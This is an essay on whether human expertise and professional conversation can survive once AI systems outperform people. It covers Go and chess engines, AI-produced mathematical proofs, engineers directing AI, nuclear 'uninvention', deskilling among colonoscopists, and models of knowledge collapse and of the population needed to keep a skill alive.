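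If practice keeps talk informative by giving people new things to talk about, Go players have had plenty of them. The study provides weaker evidence about why they improved. Strong programs reached the whole profession within a few years, so the study mostly compares one period with another, and other things changed between them. A program also judged the moves, so "better" means closer to what a program would rate highly. Shin and colleagues measured moves rather than talk, and a professional can copy an opening from an engine and win with it without being able to tell a pupil why it works.

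Players can explain some engine moves well. For generations, Go teachers told pupils not to invade a corner at the 3-3 point early in the game, because the invader gains only a small corner while the opponent gets a strong wall facing the centre. Later versions of AlphaGo routinely made this invasion. Professionals worked out that the wall is weaker than it looks if the invader leaves out a couple of second-line moves that players used to make automatically. They now teach this idea, which came from a machine, and beginners can learn it from them in the old vocabulary of walls, corners and initiative.

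AlphaGo's Move 37, in its second game against Lee, was harder. The program pressed on a stone from the fifth line, which players had thought gave away too much territory below, and commentators at first took it for a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in ten thousand. Professionals have since explained how the stone affected the rest of the board. But explaining a move afterwards is easier than finding it, and a good explanation of Move 37 doesn't guarantee that anyone will anticipate the next move like it.

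Some perfect chess play has no explanation that a person can use. Computers have solved every position with seven or fewer pieces, and some of the wins take more than 500 moves. For long stretches of these wins, no grandmaster can explain the purpose of a given move. Grandmasters know the rules and the names of the pieces, but talking about the game still doesn't help them understand what is happening.

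People still play Go and chess even though machines outperform them, so people do not always stop practising when a machine does better. But these games are about as favourable a case for continued human practice as one could pick, since the result of a game, unlike a result in mathematics, is not needed for anything else.

### Mathematicians after the autumn of 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a bulk release of results from an internal model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 open problems, of which the release fully solved 63 per cent and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent. Only ten of the results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, so for nearly all the rest mathematicians got an argument but no account of how the model found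 it.

One result from that release shows the human community coping well. The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, and OpenAI's model proved a weaker version of it. The proof needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that such a proof would, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", some of which he and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered. Number theorists could therefore analyze the proof within two weeks, using vocabulary they already had.

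Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had announced the Jacobian counterexample, worked with Claude on a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis and released it on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that this may be mathematics' Move 37. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day, but there was no paper for people to read. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first said a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, then admitted that he had been joking and the real figure was 60,000. Kevin Buzzard, an expert on formal proof at Imperial College London, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

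Mathematicians kept working on the subject after a machine had settled it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), a blog post from ten days later, lists what they did. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut the proof to about 300,000 lines and added a reading guide. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo published a 265-page exposition and then a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page account that specifies which steps are taken on trust. Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive map of the argument, linked line by line to the code.

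People also refereed a rival proof, 940 pages long, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rested on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. According to the lapse argument, people will lose this kind of judgement. They were still exercising it, faster than any journal could, even though AI had just reached the field's most sought-after result before them.

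Still, AI did much of this work too. Claude, Codex and Gemini wrote Rubinstein's 265 pages at his direction, and Claude drafted Adriazola's account. If people keep the job of explaining proofs only until AI explains them better, the reply holds for only a few years. So it matters whether people must explain and digest proofs for themselves.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, written before the autumn's results, Tao (2026) gives a reason to think that human mathematicians must do some of the work. He divides problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, writing it up clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory that students learn. AI speeds up the first two most. He expects its writing to improve too, but no author or tool can digest a proof for the community. He would not publish a result whose authors can't give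 a clear expert-level talk on it, even if a computer has checked every line.

Tao also says that human authors leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and he counts these among the main ways a field passes on its tacit knowledge. An AI-polished proof may make the hard steps read as smoothly as the easy ones. Tao came to understand how Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through Bourgain's difficult papers in his youth. A few hundred working mathematicians could keep producing papers that contain such signs. These would show what people find hard, which may differ from what an AI system finds hard and is probably more useful to a human learner.

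Others go further and say that the purpose of mathematics has always been understanding. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, says that mathematics produces human understanding, with theorems and proofs as its residue. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, say that a proof must, by definition, be something people can share and gain insight from. By that definition, AI hasn't yet outperformed mathematicians at proving things. This is a reasonable view of what mathematicians should value, but it is a weak defence against the lapse argument. The Riemann hypothesis is true whether or not Alpöge's 17 million lines count as a proof, and people who want to know whether some other statement is true will use the system that can determine this.

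Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, has better evidence, from his dealings with referees. One set of referees wanted him and his co-author to split a paper in two to make its purpose clearer. In another case, the argument was over whether to write the reasoning in terms of probability or differential equations. Nobody questioned whether the proofs were correct. Lehalle concludes that a paper has to convey why its author chose a problem and an angle, which steps in the reasoning are weak, and which steps other people can reuse. For example, one can prove Pythagoras's theorem by cutting up areas or by comparing similar triangles, and the two proofs lead a reader to different parts of mathematics.

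So mathematicians still have plenty to talk about, if anything too much. Lehalle reports that automated submissions have led several journals to stop considering new manuscripts. In late October, OpenAI described its latest manuscripts as "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and said it had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to understand them. But all this happened within weeks, among people who had trained before AI could do any of this work, so it is evidence only that a practice doesn't stop as soon as AI overtakes it.

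### When the talk survives but the best work moves on

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that the surviving talk is about the wrong work. Go players talk about Go as people play it, and mathematicians talk about proofs that people can follow, while the strongest play and the newest mathematics happen outside human practice. A newcomer who learned the human language perfectly would then be an expert on the second-best work in the field.

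A language is alive if people who practise keep using and correcting it, and it covers the best work if a fluent speaker can follow that work, criticise it and say why it succeeds. These are separate conditions. Before AI, a living language usually covered the best work, because the people who did that work were also among those using the language. Chess has a thriving language that covers most engine play tolerably well but hardly covers the 500-move endings.

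Human practice can also come to cover more of a field. Four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles got better at finding its moves, and Go players now accept the 3-3 invasion they once rejected. The quasi-Riemann proof shrank from 17 million lines to a 45-page outline in about ten days. Having an outline isn't the same as understanding the proof, and Buzzard's remark may remain true for some time. But the proof could be expressed in existing mathematical language, which nobody could have known just from the fact that an AI system had found it.

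A small body of human practice may not keep up with the rate at which AI systems produce results. Suppose AI systems produce *a* important results a year and people digest *h* of them. The human language then covers a share *h*/*a* of the new work. That share can fall towards zero while *h* holds steady or rises, so mathematicians could be busier and better informed every year and still lose touch with most of the field.

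Some invented but not absurd numbers illustrate how quickly this could happen. The October release fully solved about 234 problems. If five mathematicians needed six months to digest each solution, digesting them all would occupy about 117 groups of five, or 585 people, for a year. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

Counting results overstates the problem, because they won't all matter equally and one good idea may explain dozens of them. People could study the few that matter and leave the rest. But choosing those few well takes some understanding of the ones left out. AI could choose them, as it already does much of the explaining, but then people would be back to learning what AI systems selected.

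Even with poor coverage, people would keep the advantage of understanding the questions, because so far AI systems have mostly answered questions that people asked. Mathematicians understood what the Riemann hypothesis says, and why it matters, long before anyone could prove it. They can therefore judge whether a formal proof proves the right statement. This takes real expertise, and there is work to do. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. For as long as people choose the questions, their language will cover what is being asked, even when it doesn't cover how the answer is reached.

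Lehalle thinks that this will last, because choosing a worthwhile problem requires awareness of what hasn't been formalized. Unless people select the problems, he argues, a world where proofs take no effort would be like a market where information is free and nobody has a reason to look for it. This shows that something has to select the problems, but not that it has to be a person. An AI system that reads physics papers and runs experiments has as much contact with the world outside mathematics as many pure mathematicians do.

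The number of practitioners needed therefore depends on what they work on. If the members of a small field work only on problems small enough for people to handle, they can maintain a human language for as long as they like, and a newcomer could learn from them to judge human work. The newcomer might also learn to judge some of what AI systems produce if many of the members spend their time analysing it.

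Go would be a good game for testing whether professionals understand an engine's play or only make up stories about it. Researchers could ask them to explain why an engine prefers a certain move, then give the explanation to other players who face similar positions. If these players found the engine's choice more often than players told only the move, the explanation would reflect some real understanding of the engine's play. Repeating the test over several years would show whether human language about engine play kept up as the engines improved.

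### Whether directing AI is practice

People who examine AI's work closely often also direct what it does next. If that counts as practising the field, many more human practitioners will remain than if only work done by hand counts. In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Its engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it. They are practising software engineering in a new way if directing and reviewing count as practice, but have mostly stopped practising it if only writing code by hand counts.

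Collins and colleagues can't settle this because they have never worked out where practice ends and talk begins. They mention managers along with critics and peer reviewers, and then set managers aside as a more complicated case. Someone who runs a large technical project must understand other people's work to decide how it will proceed, but may never touch the apparatus. This unclear boundary seemed harmless when every manager oversaw hundreds of practitioners, but an engineer who directs Claude may oversee none.

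Their account of outside help is more useful. Scientists sometimes bring in someone from another field to solve a set of equations or analyse some data. The outsider can follow a formula without knowing what the project is for. The scientists are responsible for fitting the result into their own work, so they must understand the outsider's field well enough to do that. The driver who delivers heating oil to the laboratory is an extreme case. The work could not happen without the oil, but nobody would call the driver a contributor to the science.

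A person who directs AI could be a contributory expert, someone more like the oil driver, or somewhere in between. A mathematician who asks Claude for a lemma, checks it and fits it into a larger argument is using an outside specialist and remains a contributory expert. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, uses AI for routine work in roughly this way and checks its output independently. Someone who types in a famous conjecture, pays the bill and posts the answer is closer to the oil driver. Alpöge was somewhere in between, because he is an accomplished mathematician but, by his own account, Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

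Checking proofs doesn't settle the matter either. McBurnett downloaded all the Lean proofs OpenAI supplied in October and ran software to confirm that they were internally consistent. He says he didn't understand any of them. The check was worth doing, but a learner who watched him do it for a year would learn a lot about software without learning any number theory.

For the lapse argument, the name for this work matters less than whether it corrects what people say, as practice did. Practice could correct them because the tube could be knocked and the theory could fail. Directing AI can also correct them. If an engineer predicts that a change will make a program faster, has Claude make it, and finds that the program is slower, she has learned something about the program and will talk about it differently. But if she only asks Claude to make the program faster and accepts the result, she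 has said nothing that the result could contradict.

It may be hard to keep working in the first way. According to the same filing, each engineer at Anthropic contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At that rate, someone who used to write 100 lines a day would now be responsible for more than 4,500. Reading them all at ten seconds a line would take more than twelve and a half hours, so she would have to choose which parts to read, and to choose well she would need a good sense of where Claude tends to go wrong.

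Managers of human projects face the same problem and have ways around it. Collins and colleagues observe that a skilled manager knows when to discount a scientist who insists that everyone else's approach will fail and that his own is simple and ready to use. Managers can take this skill from one science to another because it concerns how scientists behave. It may not work as well with Claude, which can sound equally sure of its good and bad ideas. Collins and colleagues also describe managers who bring technical knowledge from one field to another, such as from high-energy physics to gravitational waves. These managers must learn the new field's language to do this, and they have already done technical work in some field.

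The engineers who direct Claude also have that kind of experience. Most of them learned to program by writing programs themselves, before AI could do it for them. Their success is good evidence that a practised person can direct an AI system and stay an expert, at least for a while, but it is no evidence about someone who has only ever directed one.

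## Whether human practice survives once AI does it better

The engineers who learned to program by hand will eventually retire. Human practice will last only if others replace them, and the replacements may have to learn without the entry-level jobs where today's engineers learned. Sociologists have studied a highly skilled trade that faced a similar problem for political reasons.

### Uninventing the bomb

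People often say that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons, because nobody can forget the physics. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, disagreed in a 1995 article that MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996). They accepted that the physics and the documents would survive. But weapons designers also relied on judgement that nobody had written down. If design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, this judgement would die with the people who had it. A country that later wanted the weapons back would find the work closer to inventing them than to copying them. MacKenzie and Spinardi called this uninvention, in a qualified sense, and they also made the case to newspaper readers, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

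Some of their evidence is historical. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet courier the fullest written description he could of the first bomb, with a detailed diagram, yet the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949. British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, also took years to build a bomb in Britain. The builders of the TEA lasers that Collins studied had similar trouble working from written instructions. But each country also had to create an industry from nothing, which would have taken years even if its designers had known everything they needed to.

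The designers' accounts are better evidence. They told MacKenzie and Spinardi that computer programs could not fully predict how a design would behave, so somebody had to judge how far to trust a calculation. People learned to judge this by working for years beside older designers and seeing tests contradict their predictions. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore thought a ban on testing could gradually destroy this knowledge even if the laboratories stayed open.

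The United States held its last nuclear test in 1992. Its laboratories then turned to stockpile stewardship, their term for maintaining existing weapons using computer simulations, records of old tests, and experiments that involve no nuclear explosion. The government kept paying experienced designers and hired new ones for them to teach. Benjamin Sims, a sociologist who worked at Los Alamos, criticised the uninvention thesis for treating tacit knowledge too much like a stock that individuals carry and hand over. He sees it as existing in people's dealings with one another and with their equipment. If he is right, an institution can rebuild it around different work.

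More than thirty years after full testing stopped, there are still weapons designers, so testing was not as indispensable as the simplest version of the thesis suggests. However, some knowledge disappeared where work had stopped altogether. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that staff in the weapons programme no longer knew how to make one material it had produced in the 1980s. The programme had kept few records, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. It is also uncertain whether designers who have never seen a full test judge as well as those who had, because only a full test could check this decisively.

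Stewardship suggests that people can keep a skill going for a generation on substitute work, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that human practice will survive AI. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, likewise treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament permanent, along with removing the materials, institutions and ways of talking that support the weapons. But the American government paid for stewardship because it wanted people who could vouch for the weapons. If an AI system could do that better, the money would be harder to justify.

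### Doctors, students and hobbyists

A skill can also fade in people who keep working. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. After adjusting for patients' age and sex, the odds fell by 31 per cent, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

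A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes in those months, such as how busy the doctors were or which patients they examined without AI. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London made this general point in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). In *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez grades the Polish result as a "signal", the review's label for findings that rest on one study or on a design open to other explanations.

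A newer trial found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 per cent of colonoscopies at first, 39.5 per cent with AI and 36.3 per cent after giving it up. The six experienced doctors' rates barely changed, at 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

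Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were using AI for other patients during the same months, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. Their trial could have missed a small but lasting loss among the less experienced doctors, one of whom did only 14 colonoscopies in the last phase.

Other evidence is mildly reassuring. Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unassisted detection did not decline over three years of AI use, which prompted a commentary called *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures, though the study included only six endoscopists.

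None of these researchers asked whether the doctors could still talk about what they saw, which matters more for interactional expertise than how many polyps they found. The doctors were also all still working, and a field that beginners stop entering has a more serious problem than theirs.

Computing may be starting to have that problem. National Student Clearinghouse figures, which Business Standard reported in October 2026, show that undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12 per cent that autumn. Over two years, undergraduate programmes lost 18 per cent of their students and graduate programmes 27 per cent. Overall undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. Press reports blame AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs, but the enrolment figures can't confirm this, and the fall follows years of very fast growth. If enrolment kept falling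 by 12 per cent a year, it would halve in five to six years, but nobody knows whether the decline will continue.

The closure of decomp.dev in October 2026 is a smaller case, but it fits the lapse argument more closely. The site served hobbyists who reconstruct the source code of old video games from the finished programs, which used to take teams of volunteers years. AI can now do much of this work, partly because a computer can compare the result with the original game. 404 Media reported that the site's organisers said AI had broken the community side of the work.

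Falling wages can't explain why these hobbyists' community broke up when professional Go and chess did not, because the hobbyists had never worked for money. A likelier reason is that Go players compete, and a machine's victory elsewhere doesn't spoil their own games. The hobbyists were making something together, which no longer needed doing once a machine had done it. Mathematics is somewhere in between, since people can still look for a better proof of a theorem after a machine has proved it first. Still, the closure of one site doesn't show that every hobbyist has stopped, and some people now use AI to reconstruct games that no team would have attempted.

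### Who trains the beginners

Employers may want experienced people but be unwilling to train them. Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, compares a profession's experts to a shared pasture. Every firm can hire experts whom other firms trained, so each would prefer to leave the training to others. This was true before AI, because a firm that teaches someone a general skill may lose that person to a competitor. Professions still gained new experts because firms needed beginners for routine work, and the beginners learned by doing it. This unplanned arrangement stops working if AI does the routine work.

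The first signs would be hard to recognise. Lovett cites a study of American payroll records by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. It found that in the jobs most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16 per cent relative to other workers between October 2022 and September 2025, while employment of those aged 35 to 49 grew by more than 8 per cent. The economists' August 2026 update put the gap for young workers at 19 per cent. A firm that looked only at the supply of experienced applicants would see nothing wrong. Lovett expects firms that stopped hiring beginners in 2023 to notice a shortage of experts only between 2030 and 2045.

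Beginners who do get jobs may learn less in them, and employment figures wouldn't measure this. In an experiment by Wiles and colleagues that Lovett describes, people did a task better with AI's help, but the advantage disappeared when they worked alone.

Lovett predicts that whole professions will decline, but acknowledges contrary evidence. In Denmark, for example, economists found no effect on earnings or hours during the first two years of generative AI. Lovett's argument depends on AI still needing people to check it. Lovett accepts that if AI became fully reliable, the problem would be displaced workers rather than a shortage of experts.

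This matters because the lapse argument depends on AI being almost fully reliable. Firms that rely on human checkers will eventually suffer if nobody trains any, and could agree to share the cost of training. But firms that don't need checkers will never notice that they are missing. Citizens might still want some people to understand what AI systems are doing, but then they couldn't rely on employers to train those people, however well the employers cooperated.

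### When good advice discourages learning

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community in which people learn for private reasons and add to everyone's knowledge as a by-product. Its example is Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. A programmer who solves a rare bug mainly wants her own program to work, but the answer she posts helps strangers for years. Activity on the site has fallen as programmers have turned to AI for help. The decline hurts anyone hoping to learn from programmers' talk, some of which took place there in public.

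In the model, each person has to answer two questions. One is general and the same for everybody, such as how financial markets work. The other is personal, such as which investments suit her. *X* measures how precisely the community can answer the general question, and *Y* how precisely she can answer her own:

*Y* = 1/σ² + λ₁*e* + τ

Here 1/σ² is what she knows at the start, *e* is the effort she puts into learning, λ₁ is how much that effort teaches her, and τ is the accuracy of the AI's advice about her situation. In the simplest version she gains only if she gets both answers roughly right:

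expected payoff = *G*(*X*)*G*(*Y*) − *e*ᵅ/α

*G* is the probability of being close enough for a given precision, and the last term is the cost of effort. She works until a little more effort would cost as much as it gains:

λ₁*G*(*X*)*g*(*Y*) = *e*ᵅ⁻¹

where *g* is the slope of *G*. This slope gets flatter as *Y* rises, so good advice leaves her with less reason to learn. But *G*(*X*) rises with shared knowledge, so she has more reason to learn in a community that already knows a lot.

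Her effort also adds slightly to what the next group of people, or cohort, inherits:

*X*ₜ₊₁ = 1 / [Σ² + 1/(*X*ₜ + λ₂*Ie*ₜ)]

*I* is the number of people who share their knowledge, λ₂ is how much each person's effort adds to it, and Σ² is how fast the general question changes, making old answers obsolete. Nobody is rewarded for λ₂*Ie*, the total that everyone's effort adds to the shared knowledge, although the whole community depends on it.

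The long-run outcome depends on how strongly people react to a weaker reward. If a 1 per cent smaller reward makes them cut their effort by less than 4 per cent, better AI advice reduces shared knowledge, but no finite level of accuracy destroys it. If they cut their effort by more than 4 per cent, which in the model means α < 1.25, shared knowledge eventually disappears once the advice passes a certain level of accuracy, however much there was at the start.

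An invented example shows how abrupt this can be. Suppose 100,000 people share knowledge, α is 1.2, and σ², Σ², λ₁ and λ₂ all equal 1. A community that starts with plenty of knowledge ends up as follows:

| Accuracy of AI advice (τ) | Shared knowledge in the long run (*X*) | Chance of getting the general question right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 59% |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% |

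The threshold is about 0.46, so advice can ruin this community even if it contains less than half as much information about people's situations as they had to begin with. The average payoff peaks when τ is between 0.1 and 0.2, well below the threshold. The collapse is slow, though. If τ is 0.5, *X* falls from 0.92 to 0.67 in one cohort but is still 0.32 after ten.

Larger communities can withstand better AI advice. With a million people sharing knowledge, the threshold rises to about 1.05. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, recommends larger and better-connected communities.

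A complete collapse looks like an extreme case because it assumes a response of more than 4 per cent to a 1 per cent change, and people seldom change their working hours by even 1 per cent when their pay changes by that much. Learning may be easier to give up than paid work, especially for students, but Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate how people respond. The gradual loss in the upper rows of the table doesn't require such a strong response, so it is a more realistic worry.

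The model also leaves out older experts. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that each cohort makes one choice about effort and disappears, whereas real communities contain experts who have already learned and who care about passing it on. Accurate AI advice gives them no reason to stop, because they aren't learning for their own benefit. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who can no longer have children but help provide for them in every society anthropologists have studied.

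Suppose that when τ is 0.5, such older experts contribute a steady 0.05 to the sum *X* + λ₂*Ie* in each period. This is about half of one per cent of what everyone's effort contributed before AI, yet it keeps *X* at 0.38 instead of zero. But the contribution has to continue. Today's experts had a reason to learn when they were beginners, and if today's beginners have none, nobody will replace them. Robbins has found a good way to delay the collapse, but it can prevent the collapse only if some young people still become experts.

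AI could supply the missing contribution instead. Acemoglu and colleagues add a version of their model in which AI generates general knowledge itself, as it does when it writes proofs that a computer can check. In that version, shared knowledge never falls to zero. But people in the model can use whatever the community knows without understanding it first. If Collins is right, a newcomer can't use a specialist field's knowledge this way, because knowing which results to trust takes years of immersion. A library of AI proofs could therefore keep *X* high while the number of people able to judge the proofs fell to zero.

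### How many learners a skill needs

A field may have too few learners to maintain a difficult skill, even if everyone in it still wants to learn. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich modeled this in 2004. In his model, each generation tries to copy its most skilled member. Most people end up less skilled than the person they copy, but a few do better through luck or a useful mistake, and the next generation copies the best of those.

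Let *a* be how far a typical learner falls short of the person they copy, and *b* how widely the results vary. Henrich assumed that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a longer tail on the side of high skill. With *N* learners, the average skill then changes in each generation by

−*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second grows with *N*, because a larger group is more likely to contain someone exceptional. Skill holds steady when the two cancel out, which gives a critical number of learners:

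*N*\* = exp(*a*/*b* − 0.577)

If *a* is 6 and *b* is 1, the critical number is about 227. A group of 1,000 gains about 1.5 units of skill per generation, while a group of 100 loses about 0.8. If the skill is harder to copy, so that *a* is 8, the critical number rises to almost 1,700. In the earlier cohort example, five recruits a year would sustain 200 practitioners. A group of that size might keep a skill that is easy to copy but gradually lose a harder one.

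Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland more than ten thousand years ago. Aboriginal Tasmanians later made a simpler range of tools than mainlanders did, and stopped making bone tools that their ancestors had used. Henrich argued that the isolated population was too small to maintain the harder skills.

Archaeologists have disputed this. Dwight Read argued that the Tasmanians' tools suited their environment. If so, their simpler toolkit isn't evidence that they lost the ability to make a more complicated one. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues went further, arguing that neither the models nor the archaeological record supports population size as a general explanation of cultural complexity. They also doubted that learners in small societies usually copy the best person available, since many learn from their parents. Henrich and other researchers defended the approach. The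 formula is correct given its assumptions, but it can't be used to calculate how many mathematicians the world needs, because nobody has measured *a* and *b* for mathematics.

If learners copied an AI system with a fixed skill of *S* instead of one another, there would be no critical number. The average learner would reach *S* − *a* + 0.577*b* in every generation, however many learners there were. An unlucky generation would do no lasting damage, because the next could copy the same system. If this is right, a very small group could maintain a skill that would have died out among the Tasmanians.

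But *a* might be much larger when the teacher is a machine. If an AI system uses methods that people find hard to follow, they may copy it so badly that they would learn more from a mediocre human. Improving the system doesn't help if *a* grows as fast as *S*. People would also lose Henrich's source of progress, unless they sometimes improved on the machine or found a better way to learn from it.

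The two models describe opposite effects of the same technology. An AI tutor that explains patiently makes a skill easier to copy, so fewer learners are enough to keep it alive, while an AI adviser that gives good answers makes people less willing to learn at all. The same product can do both, so much may depend on whether people ask it for explanations or answers.

### Keeping practice alive on purpose

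The most direct way to make people learn is to make the AI's advice less accurate. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a regulator can do this by adding noise to the advice. If shared knowledge has run low, the regulator should withhold the advice until that knowledge recovers, then allow advice up to the accuracy that makes people best off in the long run. Robbins replies that humanity did not solve the problem of feeding itself by spoiling children's food so that they would learn to forage.

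This objection is more serious in medicine, where taking AI away for training could harm patients. Among the less experienced Norwegian doctors, AI raised the share of patients in whom they found a polyp from about 32 to about 40 per cent, so without it they could miss polyps in about eight more patients out of a hundred. It would be better for doctors to look first without AI and then again with it. This takes longer, but the patient benefits from both examinations and the doctors learn at once what they missed.

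Airlines already do something similar. Autopilots fly modern airliners for most of each journey, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often, when conditions allowed, because it feared they were losing the skill. Airlines have a good reason to agree, since a pilot has to take over when the autopilot fails. In a field where people never had to take over from AI, there would have to be another reason to keep them in practice.

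Lovett suggests several ideas to test in the professions. Firms could require beginners to work independently for a period before using AI, and set aside some work for practice without it. Professional associations could test experienced members without AI every few years, and governments could subsidise training that firms no longer find profitable. Robbins would create senior posts for people with decades of experience, whose whole job would be to check AI output and correct the systems. These posts would give older experts a reason to stay and beginners a job to aim for, though anyone who held one would still need to have learned the work somewhere.

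How people use AI may matter more than how often. Lovett cites a trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors had to engage actively with an AI system's reasoning, and their diagnoses stayed as good as before or improved. Danry and colleagues found that people judged arguments better when an AI system framed its explanation as a question. Both studies measured how well people did while using AI, so they don't show what those people could do without it ten years later.

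Apprenticeship would need the biggest changes. Traditional apprentices paid for part of their training by doing useful work, so much of that training consisted of whatever their employer needed that week. If AI does all the useful work, the apprentice's output is worth nothing and somebody else has to pay the full cost of training. But the whole apprenticeship can then be devoted to learning. A trainee mathematician could spend a month on a problem that AI has already solved, in order to learn from working on it.

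Such an apprentice would try each problem alone and write down what she expected to happen before seeing what the AI system did. She would then defend her approach to an experienced practitioner and to other apprentices. She would learn the field's language by doing this, though the step is easy to leave out because a machine can mark her answers more cheaply. She would also need to spend time in neighbouring specialisms, as people do on a project like LIGO, or she would learn to talk only to people who do exactly what she does.

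A small field could afford all this. Supporting 200 practitioners and apprentices at $150,000 a year each would cost $30 million a year. Finding people who want to do the work for forty years may be harder. Weapons designers in the stewardship programme know that their government relies on their judgement. The volunteers at decomp.dev had worked unpaid, and paying them would not have given them back a game to reconstruct.

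## The view that people can judge AI work without interactional expertise

Paying 200 people to keep practising makes sense as a safeguard only if they are needed to judge what AI systems do, and they may not be. A farmer who knows no meteorology can tell a good weather forecaster from a bad one by writing down the forecasts and comparing them with the weather. This method works equally well whether the forecaster is a person or a machine.

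According to step 5 of the lapse argument, judging work in a field requires interactional expertise, but the farmer seems to manage without it. People could likewise judge AI systems by seeing how their advice turns out, testing them on problems with known answers, having a computer check their proofs, or seeing whether systems from different developers agree. If these methods work well enough, people would still know which systems to rely on after the specialists retired and their talk ended.

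### Judging upwards

Collins and Evans's *Rethinking Expertise* contains another argument against step 5, although they don't use it for this purpose. They distinguish between judging people who know less than the judge, about as much, and more. They hold that only the first kind of judgement, which they call downward discrimination, is reliable. Anyone with a little general science can see that the protester was wrong about radioactive crops, because they know more than he did on that point. A student ranking two professors has no such advantage, and may prefer the more confident one.

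If an AI system is better at physics than every physicist, any physicist who assesses it is judging upwards, which Collins and Evans consider unreliable. People would then lose the ability to judge the system's work when it overtook the last physicist, while the physics community was still active. The decay of conversation among physicists over the following decades would not be the cause of that loss.

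People can still judge some of the work of a system that is ahead of them overall, because it can be behind them on particular points. The models that described a neutron star of ten solar masses could recite more physics than most physicists, yet someone with a year's immersion in the field would probably have caught the mistake. Checking work is also often easier than producing it. Anthropic's researchers hadn't solved the invariant subspace problem, but they could read Claude's five-page argument and confirm it.

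So a human community can judge a superhuman system where the system performs unevenly or its work is easy to check. But performance should become more even as systems improve, and a machine could do much of the easy checking. This is a problem for the lapse argument, because the more completely AI outperforms people, the more plausible it is that they will stop practising, but the less their judgement of AI was worth to begin with.

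### What a project manager brings

Managers regularly have to judge people who know more than they do. Referred expertise, which is experience from one field used in another, helps them do this. Collins explored the idea with Gary Sanders, the LIGO project manager, in a 2007 article. *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'* asks how the head of a large project can make technical decisions that specialists respect in a science to which he has contributed no research.

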